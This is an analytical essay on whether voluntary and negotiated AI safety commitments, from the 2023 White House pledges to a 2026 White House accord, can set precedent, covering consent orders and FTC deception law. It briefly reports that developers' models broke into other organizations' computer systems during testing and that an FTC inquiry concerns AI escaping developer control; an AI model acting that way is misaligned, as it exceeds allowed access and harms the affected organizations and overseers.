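# Whether Negotiated AI Safety Commitments Can Set a Precedent for Acceptable Industry Practice

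## The safety commitments AI developers have made to governments

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Since 2023, these companies and some of their rivals have made a series of safety promises to governments, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities before release and to let outsiders look for flaws. Nearly all are voluntary commitments, meaning public safety promises that no law required the company to make.

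### Why governments have bargained

The usual explanation for relying on voluntary pledges is that they are faster than legislation. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (DWT, 2023), a law firm's note to clients, says that binding rules were expected to take time to pass and that pledges could provide some accountability in the meantime. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, found the same reasoning behind the pledges of two very different administrations: federal rules could not keep pace with new models, so the companies would monitor themselves.

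Politics also shapes these commitments. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump promised he would "never stifle" AI on the day he signed a safety accord with its developers. In Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), sources at leading developers described a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". Companies may therefore make commitments partly to prevent legislation.

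The arrangement is unusual for an industry that can do this much harm. Sanger pointed out that drug companies are not allowed to approve their own drugs. OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data center than to release the models that run in it.

### Six instruments, from weakest to strongest

In the United States, an attorney general is a government's chief legal officer. The federal attorney general heads the Department of Justice. Each state also has an attorney general, who can sue companies for breaking state law, including laws against misleading consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the federal agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law across most of the economy. One of its main powers is to act against deception, which means a misleading claim or omission that matters to a reasonable consumer's decisions.

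Safety promises reach these institutions in several legal forms, and the forms differ a good deal in force.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Against whom | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company pledge | Nobody, as a promise; the FTC or a state attorney general may act if it deceived consumers | The company that made it | That company, alone |
| Joint voluntary commitment | The same as for a company pledge | Each signatory separately | Each signatory, for its own conduct |
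| Negotiated agreement | The government that signed it, as far as the terms allow | The company that signed it | Both sides together |
| Consent order | The agency, often through a court; for a consent decree, the court | The company that accepted it | The agency or court, sometimes at the company's request |
| Litigated order | The agency or court that issued it, or the winning side through a court | The losing party | A higher court on appeal, or later the body that issued it |
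| Statute | Whichever officials or private parties the statute names | Everyone within its scope | The legislature; a court can also strike it down |

A company's pledge is typically a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. In a joint voluntary commitment, several companies make the same kind of promise together, usually at a government's invitation. Signing together adds little legal force, but it gives outsiders a common text against which to compare the signatories.

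In a negotiated agreement, a company signs a document and accepts terms in return for something that a government gives or withholds. OpenAI's agreement with California is the leading example. In a looser case, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let federal officials evaluate new models before release. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinates those reviews, and its officials are not blocking releases.

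A consent order is an agency order that a company accepts to end a case, usually without admitting a violation. When a court enters it, lawyers call it a consent decree. A litigated order is one that a court or agency issues after hearing both sides and deciding who was right. The two can look alike on paper, since both may tell a company in detail what to do.

Only a statute directly binds companies that have neither agreed to anything nor lost a case. Several states now have statutes on frontier AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes state laws that require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, with Illinois adding safety audits and California adding a process for validating AI auditors. Congress has been considering a similar bill, the FRONTIER Act.

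Executive orders fit awkwardly into this list because they are a president's instructions to federal agencies. They can put duties on private companies only where a statute already gives the president that power, and the next president can cancel them.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden's administration announced commitments from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. The companies would:

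1. test their models by red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures, with both their own staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. build ways for users to recognize AI-generated sound and images;
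6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. prioritize research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The first six commitments are concrete enough that an outsider could at least ask for evidence, but the last two are closer to aspirations. The commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

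The White House called the 2023 commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. No such federal regulation has followed, so by their own wording the commitments arguably still stand.

Critics soon found gaps in the commitments. Some involved outside oversight, but the Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that the text did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* identified a more basic omission, which was that the companies had promised to red-team their models without saying how the results would affect the decision to release one. The companies also had not agreed on when a developer should publish a model's weights for anyone to download,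 a practice that Meta favored and most of the others avoided. Ee and O'Brien left open whether the commitments would help or hinder regulation.

The commitments had early effects. Within five days, four of the seven companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. A second group of companies made similar commitments in September 2023. Biden then issued an executive order on AI. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the administration had recognized "that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough". Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

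### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organizations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included all seven companies from July 2023 and newcomers such as Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge, records that more signatories were added on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic AI and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai.

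These commitments filled much of the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, uses thresholds to link testing to release. A developer assesses a model's risks, including before deployment. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explains how it will keep risks below them. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer continues only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", it commits not to develop or deploy the model. Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in France.

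The signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to a common procedure. Each company chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and could change its approach if it told the public and gave reasons. Two companies could therefore both honor the commitments while tolerating quite different levels of danger. The commitments also defined frontier AI in relative terms, as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer could fall out of scope simply because its rivals had moved ahead.

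Before turning to thresholds, the signatories of the Seoul commitments affirmed that they would implement "current best practices related to frontier AI safety". The practices they listed match, item for item, the eight promises that seven American companies made to the White House in July 2023. Within ten months, those promises had become the stated best practice of sixteen organizations on three continents. Promises can evidently spread by copying, but it is harder to tell whether these spread to anyone who had not chosen to sign, because the Seoul list includes only organizations that agreed to be on it.

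### The June 2026 executive order

According to Axios, Trump's administration spent its first year dismantling Biden's safety measures, then changed course as models became better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that deals mainly with cybersecurity. Agencies were to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models scored high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

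Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance, and the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court. An earlier version had a 90-day review period. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), Politico's reporters described the cut to 30 days as the industry's "latest victory" in its effort to avert heavier oversight.

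Leading developers agreed to the detailed framework at a White House meeting in early August, but the administration decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the contents. The framework reportedly applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and some smaller developers feared that customers would therefore switch to "government-approved" closed models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to the secrecy: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The framework was still unpublished in September, according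 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the law firm Taft warned developers that participation, though voluntary, "may become an industry norm." That seems plausible for the practice of submitting models for review, but less so for the detailed terms, because companies that weren't part of the negotiations can't follow terms they have never seen.

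### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Over the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during testing. Infosecurity Magazine counted four such cases at Anthropic, along with incidents at Meta and OpenAI. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta.

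The substance takes up one page. As Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* set out, each company is to have four layers of controls and audits:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into systems;
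2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The third layer partly answers the old complaint about the 2023 commitments, since the companies have at least agreed to outside checks. However, the companies choose their own auditors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as an advantage because it avoids the pitfalls of government licensing. Rugaber and colleagues also observed that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures.

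The Accord contains no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Meanwhile, the FTC may be able to act against a company that breaks its public promises.

Two months later, on 3 December, the six companies met the administration's AI task force, whose vice chairs include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, and agreed to deadlines. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that they will also "aim" to have a board committee meet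 by the January date to review compliance. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Two questions

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the White House in September but did not sign the Accord, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both of their companies had joined the 2023 and Seoul commitments. Yet the Accord's text refers to what "every company" is responsible for, and Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. This leaves open whether promises like these can set a standard for every company, including those that stayed away or did not exist when the others signed.

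The other question is whether the terms of the agreements and consent orders in the middle of the ladder reflect what a court would have found the law to require, or only what each side had the resources to contest. When a company and a government settle, no judge decides which of them was right, but the terms still come to look like rules.

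## What it means for an agreement to set a precedent

"Precedent" can refer to a Supreme Court ruling or to a deal that a rival company struck, but the two constrain a company in very different ways. A binding precedent is a past decision that later courts must follow in similar cases. A persuasive precedent is one that a court may follow if it finds the reasoning convincing. Companies also read past cases for notice, or fair warning of what the law expects of them. A practical precedent is a past agreement that others copy or use as a benchmark, though nothing obliges them to.

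Suppose several frontier developers promise to hire an external auditor for each new model. The Accord's promise of an external auditor is looser, because the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) does not mention each new model.

Suppose one company, the signatory, joined the pledge. A second, the settling company, did not, but the FTC accused it of misleading customers about its safety testing, and it settled by accepting a consent order that requires an auditor for each new model. A third, the outsider, has neither signed the pledge nor settled a case.

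### Binding precedent

A court sets a binding precedent when it decides a question of law while resolving a case and has authority over the courts that later face the same question. The US Supreme Court binds every American court on questions of federal law, and a federal appeals court binds the trial courts in its region. A federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even after a full trial.

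The signatory's pledge fails this test because no court was involved. The settling company's order also fails, because although an agency issued it and a court can enforce it, nobody decided a question of law. In *Martin Marietta Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission*, a federal appeals court quoted the terms of one company's settlement with the FTC, in which the company gave up "a statement of findings of fact and conclusions of law" and any right to contest the order's validity. An order made on those terms contains instructions for one company but no legal ruling for a later court to follow.

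The order does bind the company that accepted it, and this second meaning of "binding" is easily confused with the first. In *United States v. Beatrice Foods Co.*, the government sued Beatrice for breaking an FTC consent order. The trial court imposed money penalties and ordered Beatrice to sell what it had bought in violation of the order, and Beatrice appealed. The settling company in the example therefore has to hire its auditors or risk similar sanctions. The outsider has no obligations under that order or the pledge.

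### The du Pont footnote

An agreement that cannot bind a court might still persuade one, though the leading remark on this point, in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1961), is discouraging.

The government had sued the chemical company du Pont in 1949 over its 23 percent stake in General Motors, and in 1957 the Court held that the stake violated antitrust law. As a remedy, the government wanted du Pont to give up all of its roughly 63 million shares within ten years. Du Pont proposed to keep the shares and pass their voting rights to its own shareholders, and the trial court adopted that plan with some changes. To defend the plan, du Pont's side cited several consent decrees that had not required companies to sell their shares.

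Justice Brennan's majority opinion addressed those decrees in one sentence, in footnote 12. He wrote that the circumstances surrounding "such negotiated agreements" were so different that they "cannot be persuasively cited in a litigation context". The Court then ordered du Pont to sell all its General Motors stock.

The next footnote helps explain the Court's attitude. In it, the Court reviewed the cases that judges had decided and found one clear exception to the usual practice of ordering a sale. It gave that case less weight, partly because a private company had brought it and partly because the opinion never discussed whether to order a sale. If a contested judgment loses authority when the judge gives no reasons on a point, a consent decree, where no judge had to resolve the point, can hardly have more authority.

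Footnote 12, however, concerns remedies in an antitrust case, and the Court did not specify which circumstances made negotiated agreements different. Du Pont was also citing lenient deals to win leniency for itself, whereas someone who cited the auditor promise against the outsider would probably be arguing that the outsider had done too little. That person might also cite the promise only to show that developers can audit every model at a bearable cost. The footnote doesn't clearly rule out that use, which belongs to negligence law and its standard of reasonable care. It is a much bigger obstacle to arguing that a settlement shows what the law requires.

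### Penalties for companies outside the case

Congress drew a similar line between decided and settled cases when it gave the FTC power to seek penalties from companies that were never part of a case. Villafranco and deLorimier (2026) recount that the original FTC Act of 1914 gave the agency only one weapon, an order to stop, which businesses could in effect ignore without penalty. Section 5(m)(1)(B), which Congress added in 1975, is much stronger. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission*, sets out a sequence:

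1. The FTC determines in an administrative proceeding that a practice is unfair or deceptive, and issues a final order to stop it, "other than a consent order".
2. After the order becomes final, a company engages in the same practice. It does not matter whether the order applied to that company.
3. The company has actual knowledge that the practice is unfair or deceptive and that it is unlawful.
4. The FTC sues the company in federal court for a civil penalty.

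The statute sets the maximum at $10,000 per violation, and inflation adjustments have since raised it to $53,088, according to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

The FTC sends companies a Notice of Penalty Offenses to make sure they know about earlier rulings. Its listed notices cover subjects including celebrity-style endorsements, feather and down products, and imitation coins. None is about AI safety or audits. The notice on unsupported product claims might matter to a developer that advertised safety testing it could not substantiate, depending on the earlier rulings behind the notice.

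Even if the FTC's order was litigated, a court hearing a case against someone who was not a party to it has to try the facts afresh, and either side can ask the court to review the FTC's legal conclusion that the practice was unfair or deceptive. Section 5(m)(1)(B) therefore gives an agency decision some force against non-parties but does not make it binding precedent.

In the auditor example, suppose the settling company had advertised an external audit of every model but skipped the audit for some. If it had fought the FTC and lost, the outsider could face penalties for knowingly making the same false claim. Because the company settled instead, the outsider faces no penalties by this route, even if it knew about the order. The FTC could still bring a new case against the outsider, but would have to prove it from the beginning.

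Even after a trial, Section 5(m)(1)(B) also covers only the practice that the FTC condemned, not the remedy it ordered. If the FTC found that a company had lied about audits and ordered it to hire an auditor, an outsider that never claimed to have an auditor would not have repeated the condemned practice. To apply the provision to that outsider, the FTC would first have to determine that releasing a model without an external audit is itself unfair, which would be a much bolder ruling than one about false advertising.

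The exclusion of consent orders matters more as they become more common. Villafranco and deLorimier found that the FTC has increasingly resolved disputes by consent over the past 20 to 30 years, so fewer new orders could expose outsiders to penalties.

The outsider's lawyers would still learn from the settling company's consent order what kind of audit claim the FTC objects to and what terms it will accept, but not whether a court would agree. Scholars dispute whether such orders amount to legal notice. The hotel company Wyndham raised a related question when it argued in court that it had no fair warning of the FTC's data security standards.

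State law is another possible route. The Department of Justice's *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good*, a brief to the Supreme Court about cigarette advertising, notes that courts applying Maine's consumer protection statute are to be guided by the FTC's interpretations of the federal act. A reasoned FTC decision on audit claims could therefore influence a court in Maine. A settlement in which the company waived all findings would give that court much less interpretation to use.

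### Practical precedent

A developer outside the agreement may end up hiring an auditor even if no court treats the promise as law. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that executives choosing an AI vendor need to know who assessed its safeguards, what the assessors examined and what they left out. Once several developers can answer those questions, a developer that cannot may lose sales. The FTC may also use the settling company's order as the first draft of its next settlement, and the signatory has a reason to want its rivals to bear the same costs.

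The Altria brief contains an older example of a promise that took the place of a rule. In 1970 the FTC proposed requiring cigarette makers to disclose tar and nicotine levels measured by a smoking machine. The leading manufacturers responded with a "voluntary program" to disclose tar and nicotine in their advertising. The FTC suspended work on the rule and never resumed it.

The smoking machine did not accurately reflect how much smoke people inhaled. It took a puff of fixed size once a minute, whereas people who smoked "light" cigarettes tended to take larger puffs. A 1975 study for the maker of Marlboro found that smokers of its light version took in at least as much smoke as smokers of the regular one, and the company did not share the finding with the FTC. A practice can thus spread through an industry even though it measures the wrong thing. External audits could have the same weakness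 if every developer hired auditors whose tests missed the real dangers.

The cigarette case also shows how a company can cite past dealings with a regulator in its defense. When smokers in Maine sued over the word "light", Altria argued that the FTC's guidance and consent orders reflected a federal policy that blocked the suit. The government told the Court that FTC actions generally set minimum standards and leave states free to demand more. The Court let the suit proceed. A practical precedent can therefore keep standards low as well as raise them, because a developer that had hired its auditor might similarly argue, at least to the public, that it had done everything anyone expected of it.

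### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that safety commitments can set a standard for the whole industry does not need binding precedent. It needs only the claim that a promise becomes a benchmark for companies that never made it. That claim rests on four premises:

1. The promise names a definite practice.
2. The companies that made the promise follow it.
3. Courts, regulators or rivals use the practice as a benchmark for other companies.
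4. The practice lasts long enough for the benchmark to matter.

To set a precedent, an agreement must describe a **definite practice**, and it doesn't if two companies can behave quite differently and both truthfully say that they kept the promise. Desai, whose firm sells AI audits and so has an interest in the matter, argues that the Accord has this flaw because it does not define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires. One developer might hire a demanding auditor with no ties to it, while another hires the firm that helped design its controls. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the document does not set detailed standards for what an auditor must test.

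The promise in the example is tighter because it requires an auditor for each new model, but it leaves open whether an updated version of an old model counts as new and whether the audit must finish before release. The Accord's auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company whose controls were weak by design could pass.

An agreement's wording matters too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former member of the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objects that the Accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and nobody can prove such a statement false. By law, agreements the committee negotiates with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The complaint is fair for the Accord's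 main clause, but the Accord closes with a firmer statement that the companies "are committed to doing this". The deadline the companies accepted in December is firmer still, because each company either will or will not have hired an auditor by the end of the month.

**Signatories follow it.** If the signatory audits its flagship model but regularly skips its other models, there is no practice for anyone to copy. One missed audit would not show that the practice is absent, particularly if the company admitted the lapse and corrected it. If outsiders cannot find out whether the audits took place, the signatory might be following the agreement, but nobody could rely on that.

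Companies' reasons for following the practice also matter. Before signing the Accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to use independent evaluators, Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. If they would have hired auditors without the Accord, their conduct might still set a standard, but the Accord would deserve little of the credit.

**Others use it as a benchmark.** This premise fails if courts give the promise no weight, regulators write their own requirements from scratch, and rivals that did not sign can ignore it without losing customers or lawsuits. Pressure from courts, regulators or customers alone could be enough to make it true. A regulator could copy the text of a promise that its signatories had broken, so a failure of the second premise does not always defeat the argument. That failure matters more in negligence cases,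 where courts look at industry custom, meaning what companies in a trade regularly do.

To set a precedent, an agreement has to last. A company can withdraw its promise, a new administration can lose interest, or the technology can change until the promised test no longer measures anything useful. Government orders can also be undone. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes how the Trump administration, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. A company that had agreed to an auditor in a settlement might therefore be released from that requirement before other companies felt any pressure to hire one.

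How long the practice must last depends on who is using it as a benchmark. A customer comparing two vendors needs the practice to exist this year, while a court hearing a negligence claim would usually look at what companies were doing when the harm occurred. If a legislature had copied the auditor requirement into a statute by then, the outsider would have to comply even if every original signatory had dropped its promise.

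## When a voluntary promise can be enforced against the company that made it

Six companies signed the Accord voluntarily, but a company that publicly promises something and then doesn't do it can still be breaking the law. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained that a public commitment signals what a company intends to do, so the FTC can say the company acted deceptively if it doesn't follow through. Mehta, who used to lead responsible AI policy at Google, called this the primary enforcement mechanism he was aware of. Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist, has also argued that the agency could enforce the pledge.

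The FTC would be punishing the company for deception, not for breaking its promise. A customer can sue a builder for breaking a contract even if the builder was honest, but a deception case requires showing that the company misled people about its product or conduct. A company can therefore abandon a promise without deceiving anyone, for example by clearly announcing the change before customers have relied on the old policy.

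### The test for deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" but doesn't define deception. The FTC set out its test in a 1983 policy statement. It has to show three things:

1. The company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
2. A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would have understood it in the misleading way.
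3. The claim or omission was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

Suppose a developer tells business customers that an outside auditor examines every new model before release, then releases two models without an audit. The claim is untrue for those two models. A reasonable customer would take the claim literally, and a bank choosing between vendors might well prefer one whose models are audited. The FTC wouldn't have to prove that the developer meant to mislead anyone or that any customer lost money.

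Promises are harder to fit into this test because they are neither true nor false when a company makes them. The FTC could argue that the company never intended to keep the promise, but it would need evidence of what executives were thinking. It could also argue that the promise implied something about the company's current practices. For example, if a developer leaves "we will audit every new model" on its website after it has stopped hiring auditors, customers who read the page will get a false impression of what the company does.

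The FTC has enforced voluntary promises of this kind before. Under the Safe Harbor arrangement between the United States and the European Union, which began in 2000, American companies could receive Europeans' personal data if they publicly certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC brought deception cases against companies that kept claiming to belong after their certification had lapsed. Those cases were fairly easy to prove, since a certification is either current or lapsed.

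States have their own consumer protection statutes, many modeled on Section 5. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Violating state law can also be more expensive, because many state attorneys general can seek civil penalties in their first case against a company. For a first deception offense, the FTC usually obtains only an order, and it can seek penalties if the company later violates that order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also barred the FTC from using its usual, faster method of recovering customers' money.

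Section 5 and many state laws also prohibit unfair practices. Under Section 5, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A company can violate this rule without having said anything.

### Facts, promises and aspirations

Companies rarely make claims as clear as the one about auditing every model. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI with concerns about how its products interact with children. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, responded in a statement that Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025) quotes at length. Deception law would treat the claims in that statement quite differently from one another.

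"Safety is our highest priority" is an aspiration. If a critic pointed to a rushed release, OpenAI could reply that it had weighed safety first and judged the risk to be small. Lawyers call such claims puffery when they are too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. Taylor also said that ChatGPT "today" included safeguards such as directing people to crisis helplines, which anyone could have checked that day. Taylor added that OpenAI would "soon" introduce parental controls. This promises a specific feature but gives no date, so it would be hard to call the promise broken after a month, but easy after several years.

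The line between vague claims and testable ones is less clear in practice because the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement gives. A parent who reads that safety comes first, that safeguards exist and that more are coming may conclude that the product is safe for a teenager. If it isn't, the vague claim that safety comes first has helped to mislead the parent, even though no one could disprove that claim on its own.

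A promise can also specify what a company will do but be vague about when it must do it. OpenAI's safety framework has a top risk level called "critical", at which the company has pledged to pause development until it can build better controls. Fortune (2026) reported in July that several outside safety experts believed OpenAI might have crossed that threshold, and OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. A pause is easy enough to observe, but anyone trying to prove that OpenAI should have paused would first have to show that a model had met the company's own definition of "critical", using evidence that is mostly held inside the company.

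### The wording of the Accord

The Accord's main clause reads "we believe each company should implement" the four layers of controls and audits. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the federal committee that reviews foreign investments, objected that nobody can prove such a statement false. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he wrote that any government lawyer would immediately strike "believe" and "should" from one of the committee's agreements.

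Both words weaken the clause. "Believe" makes it a statement of the signatories' opinion, and "should" limits that opinion to what companies ought to do, which leaves open what any of them will do. A company with no auditor and no board committee could therefore sincerely agree with the clause.

Martin's criticism is slightly too strong for deception law, though. Under the FTC's 1983 statement, an opinion can be deceptive if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it or if listeners reasonably take it to imply facts. If internal messages showed that an executive had signed while thinking external audits were worthless, the clause would misstate that executive's opinion. But the FTC would then be litigating one person's sincerity, which has little to do with whether the company's models are safe.

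Martin pointed out that the firmer word "will" appears near the end of the document, where the companies say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". An outsider could find out whether a company attended, but it would be hard to show that the promise was material, because few people choose a chatbot based on whether its maker attends meetings.

The best basis for a deception case is the Accord's closing sentence. As Republic World quotes it, the signatories call the controls and audits critical to a safe future and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The sentence begins "Regardless of whether this is required of companies", so a signatory couldn't easily claim it was waiting for a law. The subject also changes from the earlier "each company" to "each of our companies", so the statement is about the six signatories rather than the industry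 in general.

Others read the sentence the same way. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring summarized the Accord as six companies "committing to adopt" safety policies and audits. In a post reproduced by The Western Journal, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the leaders of every major American lab "have committed to implementing" controls and several layers of audits. He added that this should give people more confidence in the technology. If a signatory and a law firm both understood the Accord as a commitment, a reasonable customer could too. Zuckerberg's remark about confidence would also make it awkward for Meta to argue that customers didn't care about the commitment.

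Enforcement also depends on what the companies committed to. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* cites AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky, who noted that the document neither defines "alignment" and "robust internal controls" nor proposes a way to measure them. Wheeler (2026) similarly argued in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The FTC could probably prove a breach by a signatory that had no external auditor, but it would struggle to prove one by a signatory whose auditor had spent a week on a lenient review.

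The original text also had no dates, so a signatory accused of inaction could say it was still preparing. The deadlines the companies accepted in December weaken that excuse. A company that has no auditor after 31 December 2026 will find it hard to explain what it was committed to, at least if it kept telling customers it was complying with the Accord.

Chilson and Mehta are therefore right that the FTC has the legal power to act, and Martin is right that the main clause gives it very little basis for a case. A case would depend on the closing sentence and on what each company said about it afterwards. Less formal statements could matter just as much, because no rule in deception law gives a signed document more weight than a post. In September 2026, before the Accord, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work permanently inside frontier developers. According to Nautilus, OpenAI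 chief executive Sam Altman agreed on X and committed to such evaluators. The Accord doesn't mention them, but Altman's post could expose OpenAI to more legal risk than signing the Accord.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC is investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, but it has not accused any developer of breaking the Accord. A New York Times report, republished by The Indian Express, disclosed the inquiry on 30 September, a day after the Accord was signed. The agency had taken its first steps before late July, so the investigation can't have started as a way to enforce the Accord. A person familiar with the inquiry told the Times that it would probably look at harm to consumers from AI systems that escape their developers' control.

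In mid-October the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and that it planned to subpoena other organizations later. Such records would let the FTC compare what the companies told the public with what they did. The agency has not published a list of the statements it is examining.

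Neither company commented immediately when the investigation became public. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that the agency's AI enforcement had focused on companies whose marketing promised more than their products delivered, an approach that suits a case about broken promises (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). The agency has also taken a broad view of its power over the models themselves. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) found "a fairly aggressive theory" of regulating AI models as deceptive in a policy statement that the FTC proposed in July, even though the administration had ordered the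 statement as part of an effort to reduce AI regulation.

It is uncertain whether the FTC would use this power against a company for breaking a pledge that the president himself signed. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under President Biden, urged people to take reports of the investigation "with a huge grain of salt". Formosa Deportiva's *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police* recounts an interview in which she said Ferguson had openly acknowledged that Trump alone decides what the agency does. Khan is a political opponent of the administration, but her concern is reasonable. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December deadlines with the companies, so the official who would bring a case is helping to manage the arrangement.

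State attorneys general don't answer to the president, and they have already gone to court.

### The state lawsuits

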